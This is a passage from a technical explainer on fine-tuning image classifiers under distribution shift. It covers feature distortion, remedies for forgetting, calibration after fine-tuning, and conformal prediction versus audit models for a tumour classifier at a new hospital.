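| Method | v | b₁ | b₂ | Answer for x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | Answer for x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 |
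|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

During full fine-tuning, v and b₁ grow together, with v² − b₁² staying at −1, until their product reaches 2. The network is then correct on all the fine-tuning data, so training stops, but b₂ has not changed and the network's output for the unseen texture is too low.

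The general theorem applies when the pretrained features respond to some input directions that the fine-tuning data doesn't cover. Throughout full fine-tuning, the error on data that includes those directions then stays above a bound. The bound is higher the further the final layer starts from the ideal one, and lower if the pretrained features are inaccurate. The proof has two cases. If the final layer stays far from the ideal one, the network is wrong on the uncovered directions. If it gets close, the features on the covered directions have changed too, and the network is wrong there. In the example, by the time v reached 2, b₁ would be 2.24 and the answer for x₁ = 1 would be 4.47.

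With perfect features, linear probing makes no error outside the fine-tuning data, while full fine-tuning always makes some. Full fine-tuning does better than linear probing on the fine-tuning distribution when the features are imperfect, because it can correct them.

Kumar and colleagues then tested real networks on ten distribution shifts. For example, they fine-tuned on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, and they fine-tuned on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. Other tests used variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, or new subtypes of known categories.

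| Method | Accuracy on the fine-tuning distribution | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts, all but the two collections that closely imitate the original data. The gap was by far the largest on the sketch test, where linear probing scored 79.7% and full fine-tuning 55.5%, but without that test linear probing would still lead by about five points on average. Early stopping did not close the gap, even when the researchers used labels from the shifted images to choose the stopping point and learning rate. Full fine-tuning then reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

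The best method trained the final layer first and then the whole network, which is roughly the order Fergus used for British animals. The final layer is nearly right when the second phase begins, so the gradients are small and the features change little. On one dataset, the features changed about a twentieth as much as in ordinary fine-tuning.

### Networks that start with a good final layer

CLIP classifies images by matching them with text, so an operator can build its final layer from descriptions such as "a photo of a lemon" instead of starting with random weights. The network can then classify images before any fine-tuning. If Kumar and colleagues' account is right, this should prevent much of the damage from fine-tuning.

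Such a starting point prevents only some of the loss. Nam, Heo and Lee (*Lipsum-FT*, 2024) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet from one. Accuracy rose from 68.2% to 82.8% on ImageNet but fell from 52.1% to 39.2% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older network had misclassified. The features of shifted images also moved further than those of the fine-tuning images, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Nam and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning weakens the link between CLIP's image network and its text network. Among the methods they compared, those that least changed the match between images and random text also kept more of their accuracy on shifted images.

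The final layer that fine-tuning starts from still seems to matter. Fine-tuned CLIP networks of the same size averaged 48.1% accuracy on four ImageNet shifts in Kumar and colleagues' tests and 57.1% in Nam and colleagues'. The teams' training recipes may have differed in other ways, so the final layer may not explain the whole gap.

Training the final layer first is less useful for these networks. Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, fine-tuned CLIP on one style of image and tested it on three others. The two-step method averaged 60.0%, compared with 61.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) also found the two-step method generally ineffective for large vision networks, particularly with few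 target images.

### Catastrophic forgetting and its remedies

**Catastrophic forgetting** is the abrupt loss of an earlier skill when a network learns a new one. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) that training on the second task changes weights the first task depends on. For the tumour classifier, the first task is classifying slides from the source hospitals. Language models can also lose behaviour they learned in safety training.

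One remedy is to average the old weights with the new ones. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, call this WiSE-FT. If θ₀ is the original set of weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned set, the operator uses

(1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁

where α is between 0 and 1, and 0.5 is a reasonable default. If fine-tuning changed only the final layer, this is the same as averaging the two networks' logits. Suppose the tumour logit minus the normal logit is 3 in the old network and −1 in the new one. The average is 1, so the more confident network decides the answer. This helps because the original CLIP tended to be more confident on shifted images, where it was better, and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet.

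Averaging all the layers of two unrelated networks would give an accuracy no better than chance. It works here because fine-tuning starts from the original weights, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets. With a large version of CLIP, the halfway average beat both networks:

| Weights | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
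| Average of the two | 86.8% | 76.9% |

A second remedy, **elastic weight consolidation** (EWC), penalises changes to the weights that the source task depends on most. Kirkpatrick and colleagues add a penalty to the loss on the target data:

loss = target loss + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

Fᵢ, the importance of weight i, is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the source labels with respect to that weight. λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.5 adds a penalty of 1.25 if its importance is 10, but only 0.0125 if its importance is 0.1. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that holds each weight near its old value, with stiffer springs on the important weights.

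The EWC formula comes from the Laplace approximation that Roy and colleagues used for uncertainty, with the source data's posterior serving as the prior for the target data. A developer can calculate the importance values before sharing the network, so the hospital doesn't need the source slides. In an early test, a network learned to read handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled in one order, then in another. Ordinary training on the second task erased the first skill. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved the first skill better but prevented the network from learning the second task properly. EWC let the network learn the second task while retaining the first skill.

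Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the change itself, which leaves less room to overwrite what the network knows but also less room to learn.

The last remedy, replay, mixes source examples into the fine-tuning data, so that the gradients also reflect errors on the old task. It requires the source data or similar data. Under concept shift, it also biases the network's predictions in the new domain. For example, 95% of the patches with dark nuclei are tumour at the source hospitals, but only 20% are at the new one. If such patches are equally common in both datasets and look the same, a network trained on 80% target data and 20% source data will predict a tumour probability of 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.35. With equal amounts of both, the probability is 0.575, and the network goes back to labelling these patches "tumour" at the new hospital.

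### How much of the gain the remedies keep

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues compared several methods on the same version of CLIP. In the table, the new styles are the photographs, sketches, paintings or clip art left out of fine-tuning. The camera-trap scores are F1 averaged over species. The first is for new images from the kinds of location used in fine-tuning, and the second is for images from new locations. "Model soup" means averaging the weights of five separately fine-tuned networks. GMixout, their method, trains a random tenth of the weights at a time and holds the rest at a running average.

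| Method | ImageNet | Four ImageNet shifts | New styles | Camera traps, familiar locations | Camera traps, new locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.2 | 59.1 | 70.1 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 83.7 | 56.5 | 61.5 | 46.5 | 36.4 |
| Linear probing | 77.0 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 31.6 | 24.7 |
| LoRA | 83.7 | 59.9 | 69.0 | 49.7 | 35.9 |
| Model soup | 84.4 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 46.8 | 37.6 |
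| GMixout | 82.8 | 60.7 | 72.6 | 51.8 | 38.4 |

The camera-trap results show that fine-tuning can also help outside the new domain. The original CLIP could hardly identify the animals, and full fine-tuning quadrupled its score at familiar locations and almost tripled it at new ones. Fine-tuning lowered scores on new styles of image, where the original network was already good. So the effect of fine-tuning outside the new domain depends on how well the original network performed there.

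LoRA kept the full gain on ImageNet and avoided most of the loss on new styles. Linear probing, which freezes the features, lost about as much as full fine-tuning on both sets of shifted images, perhaps because the original final layer, built from text, suited those images better than one trained on the target.

Remedies that keep a network close to its original weights can limit its performance when the original network is poor. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports that averaging the old and new weights equally lowered the fine-tuned network's camera-trap score from 47.2 to 38.6 at familiar locations and from 35.6 to 30.8 at new ones. Giving the fine-tuned weights 80% of the total raised the scores to 44.8 and 33.1, still below plain fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues had found that equal averaging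 improved results on camera traps. Their larger version of CLIP may explain the difference.

Morelli and colleagues also penalised changes in the features instead of the weights. They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each image's features as a combination of a few visual concepts, such as "ladder" or "red paint", drawn from a large dictionary. After ordinary fine-tuning, the features shared only 19% of their active concepts with the original network's. The penalty discouraged the network from activating concepts that the original did not activate for the same image, but let it change how strongly it activated the others. The penalty raised the overlap to 78%.

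With this dictionary-based penalty, accuracy was 82.9% on ImageNet and 64.6% on its four distribution shifts, compared with 81.3% and 59.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. A much simpler penalty on the squared change in the features did almost as well, with 82.8% and 64.5%. The dictionary made a larger difference on camera-trap images from new locations, where it scored 38.1 (varying by 1.6 points between runs), compared with 34.7 for the simpler penalty and 35.6 for ordinary fine-tuning.

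For language models, EWC and replay remain standard remedies for forgetting, and *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) uses both. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a text network, on four tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 0.6% with LoRA, compared with 15.5% for the best version of EWC. But LoRA's average final accuracy across the tasks was lower, at 59.5% compared with 67.0% for EWC. Forgetting alone is a poor basis for choosing a method, because a network can forget little simply because it learned little.

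LoRA sometimes learns the target task better than full fine-tuning does, and it sometimes forgets more. In *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models* (2026), LoRA beat full fine-tuning on the target task for five of six vision networks. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), LoRA cut a language model's accuracy on unrelated tests by 6.0 points, while full fine-tuning cut it by 1.9 points with a small training set and 4.7 with a larger one.

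The same paper tested replay with general web text, which made up half of the training data. With the small training set, replay reduced the drop in scores on unrelated tests from 1.9 points to 1.4, but accuracy on one of the two healthcare tests fell from 66.3% to 65.6%. Replay helped less with more training data. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a much larger benefit. With LoRA fine-tuning, approximate replay reduced forgetting about threefold, and more than sevenfold with a light penalty added, without reducing what the model learned.

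*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) points out that replay is often impractical because developers rarely release the training data for modern language models. Its method needs no old data and limits forgetting by adjusting only the learning rate.

The learning rate matters for image classifiers too. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The resulting models differed in accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet, but by as much as 8 points on shifted images. A hospital that chose its settings using only its own validation slides would probably not notice such a difference. To measure it, the hospital would need some labelled slides from elsewhere, such as the source hospitals.

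### What fine-tuning does to confidence

Nam and colleagues measured calibration error (ECE) and cross-entropy loss on test images as well as accuracy, which does not show whether a fine-tuned network's probabilities are still reliable. They fine-tuned one copy of CLIP on photographs from DomainNet, a collection of objects shown in several styles, and another on ImageNet. In each cell, the first figure is for the original network and the second is for the fine-tuned one.

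| Test images | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet photographs (target) | 82.5 → 88.5 | 2.5 → 2.4 | 0.73 → 0.45 |
| DomainNet paintings | 66.7 → 62.5 | 2.0 → 12.3 | 1.50 → 1.84 |
| DomainNet sketches | 56.9 → 50.6 | 2.1 → 18.4 | 2.05 → 2.82 |
| ImageNet (target) | 68.2 → 82.8 | 1.9 → 3.4 | 1.18 → 0.62 |
| ImageNet-V2, a close imitation | 62.0 → 72.6 | 2.3 → 7.5 | 1.49 → 1.13 |
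| ImageNet sketches | 46.7 → 48.0 | 4.5 → 15.9 | 2.25 → 2.55 |
| ImageNet-A | 52.1 → 39.2 | 7.6 → 23.4 | 1.93 → 2.77 |

After fine-tuning, calibration stayed good on the target images and the loss fell sharply. But calibration error rose under every further shift, by a factor of three or more in most rows. The clearest warning comes from the ImageNet sketches, where fine-tuning slightly improved accuracy but made the probabilities much worse. An operator who checked only accuracy would have missed this harm.

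The likely cause is that training keeps raising confidence after the answers are already right, which is how Guo and colleagues explained overconfidence in general. Nothing in the fine-tuning data limits this rise on other kinds of image. Language models show a similar pattern. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that the average log-probability models gave to most of their own outputs rose during fine-tuning, whether or not the quality of those outputs had improved. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions were significantly worse calibrated than their base models.

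Penalties on the outputs protected CLIP's calibration better than a penalty on the weights. Penalising distance from the original weights left the calibration error on ImageNet sketches at 15.8 points, almost the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. Training the network to keep its predictions close to the original's reduced the error to 8.3 points. Nam and colleagues' own method, which penalises changes in the match between each image and random strings of text, reduced it to 8.8 points. This method also raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 39.2% to 49.9% and gave slightly higher accuracy on ImageNet itself than ordinary fine-tuning did.

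Lighter forms of tuning do not necessarily harm calibration. Prompt tuning freezes CLIP and trains only a few numbers that replace words in the class descriptions. *M-PFT* (2026) measured calibration error under four ImageNet shifts and found an average of 3.9 points for the original network, 3.0 after standard prompt tuning, and 2.0 with a version designed to improve calibration.

Fine-tuning can even improve a model's confidence estimates if it trains them directly. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to report how confident it was. The model's accuracy hardly changed, but its confidence became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, both on the kinds of question used in training and on legal and medical questions it had not been trained on.

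### Recalibrating a fine-tuned network

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, ran the broadest test of calibration under realistic shifts. They trained 420 networks for eight tasks, including tumour detection under the stain changes of Camelyon17. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch. Nam and colleagues instead compared fine-tuned networks with the same pretrained network before fine-tuning, so the two findings do not conflict. A hospital that has to train on its own labels should still start from a pretrained model.

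Even these fine-tuned networks benefited from further correction. The most consistent method for a single network was temperature scaling, with photographs of textures added to the images used to choose the temperature. The researchers added about one texture photograph, unrelated to the task, for every ten of those images. This presumably works because the unfamiliar photographs reveal how overconfident the network is away from its training data. The correction often made calibration worse on images like the fine-tuning set, so a hospital has to decide whether calibration matters more on those images or on unfamiliar ones.

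Changing the loss during fine-tuning also helped. Label smoothing lowers a training label from 100% to a slightly smaller figure, such as 97.5% for a task with two classes, and entropy regularisation rewards less certain predictions. Used together without any later correction, they gave the best calibration under shift on six of the eight tasks, though calibration on familiar images again sometimes got worse.

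The best results overall came from ensembles of three fine-tuned networks. Roschewitz and colleagues advise applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging, and leaving out the texture photographs, which often made ensembles worse. Fine-tuning several large networks takes a lot of computation. In *Uncertainty modeling for fine-tuned implicit functions*, Susmelj, Macuglia and colleagues (2024) reduced it by training one network with dropout on the source data, drawing several thinned copies from it, and fine-tuning each copy separately. This matched a full ensemble's accuracy and calibration, though the task was to reconstruct three-dimensional shapes from sparse data, including spine scans.

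### The next shift meets the new network

A hospital that fine-tunes its network can't keep the old calibration temperature or referral threshold, because the network now assigns a different probability to the same patch. It can choose new values using labelled slides held out from fine-tuning, and these values will suit similar slides, but they may not suit slides from another scanner. Likewise, values chosen for a camera-trap classifier may not suit images with new vegetation or species.

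In Nam and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning raised the network's accuracy on ImageNet sketches from 47% to 48%. If all of the calibration error is overconfidence, its average confidence rose from 51% to 64%. A rule that refers uncertain cases to a person would therefore refer fewer of these images after fine-tuning, although the network made almost as many mistakes.

Uncertainty estimates are still necessary after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can correct the errors that the labels reveal, but later inputs may differ from the fine-tuning data just as the target data differed from the source data. If the fine-tuned network is more overconfident on such inputs than the original network was, uncertainty estimates become more important.

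The original network may help to correct the fine-tuned network's confidence. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the two networks' logits for each image and uses the difference to rescale the fine-tuned network's confidence without changing its answer. This improved calibration across 11 datasets and five ways of fine-tuning, including on classes absent from the fine-tuning data, where confidence was especially unreliable. The method needs no further training, but it requires keeping both networks and running them on every image.

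## With few new labels: update the classifier or learn where it fails?

Suppose the new hospital's pathologists have time to label a few hundred patches. The hospital can use these labels to fine-tune the network, to correct its confidence, or to train an audit model, a second model that predicts whether the network is right on a given patch. These uses compete for labels, because a label used for training can't also be used to test the result.

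### One to three examples per class

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning is All You Need for Source-free Domain Adaptation*, found that fine-tuning a whole network on a handful of images usually didn't make it memorise them, despite the small number. They compared fine-tuning on a few labelled images per class with six methods that adapt a network using only unlabelled target images, including SHOT. For fine-tuning, they trained the final layer first and then all layers, which limits the distortion of good features. The table gives results for four datasets, averaged over every pair of source and target domains.

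| Dataset | No adaptation | Best of six methods without labels | 1 label per class | 3 labels per class | 5 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office31 (31 kinds of office object) | 77.6% | 90.2% | 82.9% | 88.9% | 90.9% |
| OfficeHome (65 kinds of everyday object) | 59.3% | 72.1% | 63.6% | 71.9% | 74.6% |
| VLCS (5 classes, from four photograph collections) | 56.7% | 71.3% | 64.8% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
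| TerraIncognita (10 kinds of animal, four camera-trap sites) | 29.2% | 31.0% | 41.0% | 49.0% | 55.4% |

Using three labels per class roughly matched the best label-free method on the first two datasets and beat it on the others. This comparison favors the label-free methods, because their column shows whichever of the six scored highest on the test images. On VLCS, 20 labels (three training images and one validation image per class) raised accuracy by 16 points.

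Fine-tuning on a few labels did less well on a fifth dataset, VisDA, where networks learn from synthetic images and then classify real ones. The best label-free method reached 86.8% with about 44,000 unlabelled images available. Fine-tuning needed 50 labels per class, or 600 in total, to reach 86.2%.

The label-free methods failed under three conditions. The first was a badly chosen learning rate. Lee and colleagues tried five rates, from a tenth to ten times the published one. The worst rate lowered SHOT's accuracy by 13 points on OfficeHome and that of another method, AaD, by 51 points on Office31. A label-free criterion for choosing the rate did not correlate positively with accuracy.

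Adaptation also worked less well when the unlabelled target images included classes that the network had never learned. In one test on OfficeHome, including them lowered the strongest method's score from 75.1% to 67.3%, which was still above the unadapted network's 64.4%. People who label images can leave out images of these classes.

The third condition was a change in class frequencies. On TerraIncognita, where the frequencies differed most between sites, five of the six methods did worse than no adaptation. Lee and colleagues also used a version of OfficeHome in which the classes common in the source were rare in the target. The best label-free method scored 63.1% on it, compared with 72.0% for fine-tuning on three labels per class. Later methods, such as Nielen and colleagues' class balancing, partly address this weakness.

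Lee and colleagues think the networks didn't memorise their few labels because the source and target tasks have the same classes. They repeated the OfficeHome test with a network that had learned only ImageNet's classes. With one label per class, full fine-tuning of that network reached 31.7%, well below the 42.6% from training the final layer alone. For the network trained on the source domain, full fine-tuning did better than training the final layer alone, at 64.5% against 62.3%. The ImageNet network also had to start with a new final layer, so feature distortion could explain part of the difference.

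A hospital should discount these results a little. The single-label runs used a learning rate that the researchers had chosen using three labels per class. Results usually varied by only one to three points between runs, but they were averages over several pairs of domains, and one hospital's result could vary more. The labelled sets also contained equal numbers of each class. If a lesion appears in 1% of patches, a pathologist would have to look at about 300 random patches to find three examples.

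In *Asymmetric Co-Training for Source-Free Few-Shot Domain Adaptation*, Li and Wu (2025) report that their method outperformed both the label-free methods and plain few-shot fine-tuning on four benchmarks. They train two final layers on altered copies of the labelled images, penalise departures from the original network's answers, and then make the two layers agree. They also criticise how Lee and colleagues divided the target data. Their own design tests on every unlabelled target image and keeps no labels for validation, so an operator has none for choosing the method's settings.

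### Correcting confidence with target labels

The cheapest use of target labels is to choose a new temperature. Unlike source labels, they come from the distribution where the correction will apply. If p_k is the network's probability for class k, a temperature of T gives

new p_k = p_k^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Changing the temperature raises every class probability to the same positive power and rescales the results to sum to 1. This never reverses the order of two classes, so the top class stays the same at every temperature and accuracy doesn't change.

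What the correction does repair is average confidence. With two classes, let m be the gap between the two logits for a patch. At the temperature with the lowest cross-entropy loss, the labelled patches satisfy

Σ m × (confidence − correct) = 0

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Confidence and accuracy then agree on average, with more weight on patches where the gap is large.

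A network's average confidence can match its overall accuracy even when its confidence is badly wrong for one group of patches. Suppose the network gives every patch a confidence of 0.95. It is right on 95% of ordinary patches but only 20% of patches with dark nuclei, which make up 5% of the total. Its accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.20, or about 0.91. The best temperature is about 1.26, which lowers every confidence to 0.91. Confidence now matches overall accuracy, but the network still classifies the dark patches as tumour with a confidence of 0.91 when 80% of them are normal. No temperature could fix this, because the network's outputs are the same for both groups. With two classes, temperature also can't lower confidence below 50%.

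In return, the hospital has to estimate only one number, the network's accuracy. With labels for a hundred randomly chosen examples, it could do so with a standard error of about 0.03.

### A guarantee that holds only on average

Conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels, can give a valid guarantee at the new hospital if the operator calibrates it on labels from there. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that only the calibration cases and the new case have to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on where the network's training data came from.

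In split conformal prediction, the operator keeps the network unchanged and sets aside labelled cases that were not used to train it. Suppose the hospital has 99 such patches and wants prediction sets that contain the true label 90% of the time.

1. Score each calibration patch by how badly the network did on it. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true label.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. With n cases and a permitted error rate α, the position is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
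3. For a new patch, work out the score that each possible label would have, and output every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.70, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.30. A patch with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 gets one label, while a patch with 0.60 and 0.40 gets both. The hospital could refer the second patch to a pathologist, much as under the abstention rule.

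The guarantee is

P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α

This probability is also called coverage, although in selective classification that word means the share of cases answered. If the new patch is exchangeable with the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the patch's true label. This proof doesn't require the network to be accurate, but a poor network produces larger sets.

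With only eight labels, the threshold would have to be the ninth smallest of eight scores, so it is set to infinity and every set contains every label. The standard deviation of actual coverage across calibration samples is about three percentage points with 99 labels and about one with 999. *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (2025) found that small samples also made the sets larger on ImageNet, and proposes adding unlabelled cases to make the threshold more stable.

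The larger weakness is that the 90% is an average over all cases. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has memorised 90% of the population and learned nothing that applies to the rest. Prediction sets that contain the right label for every memorised case, but for none of the others, still reach 90% coverage, even though the others are the cases where the sets are needed.

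The dark nuclei cause a milder version of the same failure. The network is right on 91% of all patches, so with enough calibration labels the threshold ends up at the score of a correct answer, and each prediction set contains only the network's top label. Coverage is 91% overall but 20% on the dark patches.

Without strong assumptions, it is generally impossible to guarantee 90% coverage for every possible input from a finite sample, unless the prediction sets are so large that they are useless. Zhou and colleagues pursue the weaker goal of high coverage among the cases where the old network is likely to be wrong.

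### Training a model on the old model's mistakes

The method first splits the labelled target cases into two random halves. Each case in the first half gets a mark of 1 if the old network's top answer was right and 0 if not, and the audit model learns to predict this mark. In the experiments, the audit model was a random forest averaging 300 decision trees. Its inputs included the old network's features, its confidence and entropy, and the distance from each case to the source data.

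The next step turns the audit model's output r, the estimated chance that the old network is right, into new class probabilities. With two classes, the old network's answer gets r and the other class gets 1 − r. If the audit model estimates that the network is right on only 20% of dark patches, a dark patch that the network classifies as tumour gets a probability of 0.20 for tumour and 0.80 for normal. The second half of the labels then sets a conformal threshold for these new probabilities.

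In a problem with two classes, identifying an error also identifies the right label, because only one other label is possible. Zhou and colleagues prove that if r converges to the true chance that the old network is right, the new probabilities converge to the true p(y|x) in the target domain. An accurate audit model is then an accurate classifier for the new hospital, built on the old network's frozen features, so learning where the classifier fails is equivalent here to updating it.

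With more than two classes, knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't reveal the right one, so the remaining probability, 1 − r, has to be divided among the other classes. Zhou and colleagues mostly divide it according to how often each class was the right answer when the old network was wrong in the first half. One alternative keeps the old network's proportions for those classes, and another trains a further model only on the mistakes.

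A second version of the method keeps the old network's probabilities and uses the audit model only to sort cases into groups by reliability, with thresholds that vary between groups. This guarantees 90% coverage within each group that the audit model defines. For groups defined by the network's true reliability, the guarantee can fall short by up to

(1 + α) × (share of all cases in the wrong group) / (share of cases that truly belong to the group)

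If a tenth of cases are truly unreliable and the audit model misplaces 2% of all cases, the shortfall could be 1.1 × 0.02/0.10, or 22 points, which would lower the guarantee for the unreliable cases to 68%.

### The audit model against retraining and recalibration

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on three target populations, each made up mostly of familiar cases. In synthetic data with five classes, 10% of cases had labels assigned at random, so no classifier could do better than guess on them. In Camelyon17, the old network was trained on patches from one hospital, and 10% of the target patches came from another. In CIFAR-10, 10% of the photographs had severely altered contrast.

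The table shows results with 500 target labels. Hard cases are those where the old network is usually wrong. For the images, these are cases where the network was right on at most a third of the 50 most similar cases in a separate labelled sample. Set size is the average number of labels per set over all cases. Every method came close to 90% coverage overall.

| Method | Synthetic, hard cases covered | Set size | Camelyon17, hard cases covered | Set size | CIFAR-10, hard cases covered | Set size |
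|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old network | 45% | 1.21 | 20% | 1.04 | 44% | 1.94 |
| Recalibrated | 45% | 1.48 | 27% | 1.07 | 51% | 2.43 |
| Retrained | 70% | 2.64 | 89% | 1.25 | 80% | 7.27 |
| Audit, new probabilities | 78% | 1.79 | 79% | 1.05 | 86% | 3.74 |
| Audit, varying thresholds | 85% | 1.97 | 84% | 1.09 | 77% | 3.06 |

Recalibration barely helped on the hard cases, as the dark-nucleus example would suggest. The audit model helped a lot, and its label sets stayed fairly small because it enlarged them mainly where the old network was unreliable. On hard CIFAR-10 photographs, the version with new probabilities returned an average of 8.2 of the ten labels. Sets that large accurately reflect the uncertainty, but somebody else still has to classify the photographs.

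On CIFAR-10, the retrained network's prediction sets averaged more than seven of the ten labels, which makes them nearly useless. But on Camelyon17, the retrained network covered more of the hard cases than either version of the audit model. Zhou and colleagues call its sets there overly conservative. They were larger than the audit model's over all patches, but the comparison is different on the hard patches.

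| Labels | Retrained, hard cases covered | Set size on hard cases | Audit (new probabilities), hard cases covered | Set size on hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86% | 1.26 | 64% | 1.51 |
| 500 | 89% | 1.36 | 79% | 1.49 |
| 1,000 | 89% | 1.35 | 87% | 1.38 |
| 2,000 | 91% | 1.21 | 90% | 1.32 |

The retrained network covered more hard patches with smaller sets at every number of labels. This is likely because these patches are hard only for the old network. Another network can learn what tumour looks like at the second hospital, though it could not learn random labels. The two methods also converge as the number of labels grows, which fits the argument that an audit model for two classes is effectively a new classifier.

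The number of labels from the new hospital probably matters more than the total. With 500 labels, half of them for training and a tenth from the new hospital, the audit model trained on only about 25 of that hospital's patches. When Zhou and colleagues raised the new hospital's share to 40%, the model trained on about 100. Coverage of the hard cases then rose to 91% with the audit model's new probabilities, compared with 89% for retraining, and the audit model's sets were smaller.

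These experiments did not compare the audit model with fine-tuning, the most important alternative. The retrained networks learned from scratch, sometimes from only 100 patches, while the audit model could build on the old network's features. Fine-tuning would also have used those features, and Lee and colleagues found that it can work with a few labels per class. The audit model's advantage over retraining is therefore weak evidence that it would beat fine-tuning.

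### When each choice wins

The best choice depends mostly on the type of shift. If the old network has become less accurate by about the same amount everywhere, fitting a single temperature is enough, and fitting anything larger risks learning noise. If it fails on a recognisable group of cases that have a clear right answer, such as tissue in a new stain, fine-tuning can teach it that answer. An audit model can also correct these cases when there are two classes, but with many classes it mostly shows which answers to distrust.

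When the hard cases are ambiguous, more training can't resolve them, so an audit model is easier to justify than retraining. It adds less if the old network's uncertainty already identified the ambiguous cases. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a covariate shift that doubled the share of ambiguous cases without changing the label probabilities for any given input. With 500 labels, the old network already covered 75% of the hard cases, and the audit model raised this only to 82%. Retraining covered 73%, with much larger prediction sets.

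With a few dozen labels, the evidence favours fine-tuning, at least for tasks with few classes. An audit model learns from the old network's mistakes, and a small set of labels contains few of them. If the network is right 90% of the time and the hospital has 200 labels, the half used for training contains about ten mistakes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a good audit model can be hard to obtain with very little data, and that splitting the labels makes this harder. With several hundred labels or more, the audit model becomes a serious option. Retraining a small network from scratch also eventually catches up on average set size. In the synthetic test with 5,000 labels, its average fell to 1.74, close to the audit model's 1.71, but it still covered fewer of the hard cases (73% against 87%).

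The audit model is more practical than fine-tuning when the network is large, though none of these experiments varied the network's size. Training a random forest takes little compute, however large the network it audits. A basic version needs only the network's probabilities, so it could work with a commercial model whose weights the hospital can't change.

A hospital with enough labels can use some of them to choose between the two approaches. Zhou and colleagues use held-out labels to compare retraining with the audit model on the cases that the audit model flags as unreliable. They choose the audit model only if its coverage on those cases is significantly higher. On the synthetic data, the version that varies the thresholds produced prediction sets averaging 3.76 labels with 200 labeled target examples, which suggests that retraining was usually selected. With 1,000 examples, the sets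 averaged 1.95 labels, almost the same as the audit model's 1.92. A hospital could run the same comparison with a fine-tuned network in place of the retrained one.

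## Which approach is safer in use?

Held-out labels can show which approach works better when tested. Safety also depends on how each approach fails later and how soon someone would notice.

| Approach | Possible failure | What would show it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Confident wrong answers | Checking a random sample of accepted answers | Weeks |
| Fixed weights | More referrals than reviewers can handle | The referral rate | Days |
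| Fine-tuned, then fixed | Worse results on cases that the old network handled well | Running both networks on stored labelled cases | Before release, if enough stored cases are of the affected kind |
| Updates itself during use | Accuracy that falls as the weights change | Repeating a test on stored labelled cases | At the next test |

The exact times depend on how many cases a hospital has and how many its pathologists can check.

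### Confident errors and too many referrals

The tumour classifier described earlier gives every patch a confidence of 0.95 but is wrong on 80% of patches with dark nuclei, which raises its overall error rate from 5% to almost 9%. If the hospital refers only answers below 0.90, the referral rate stays at zero and the hospital gets no warning.

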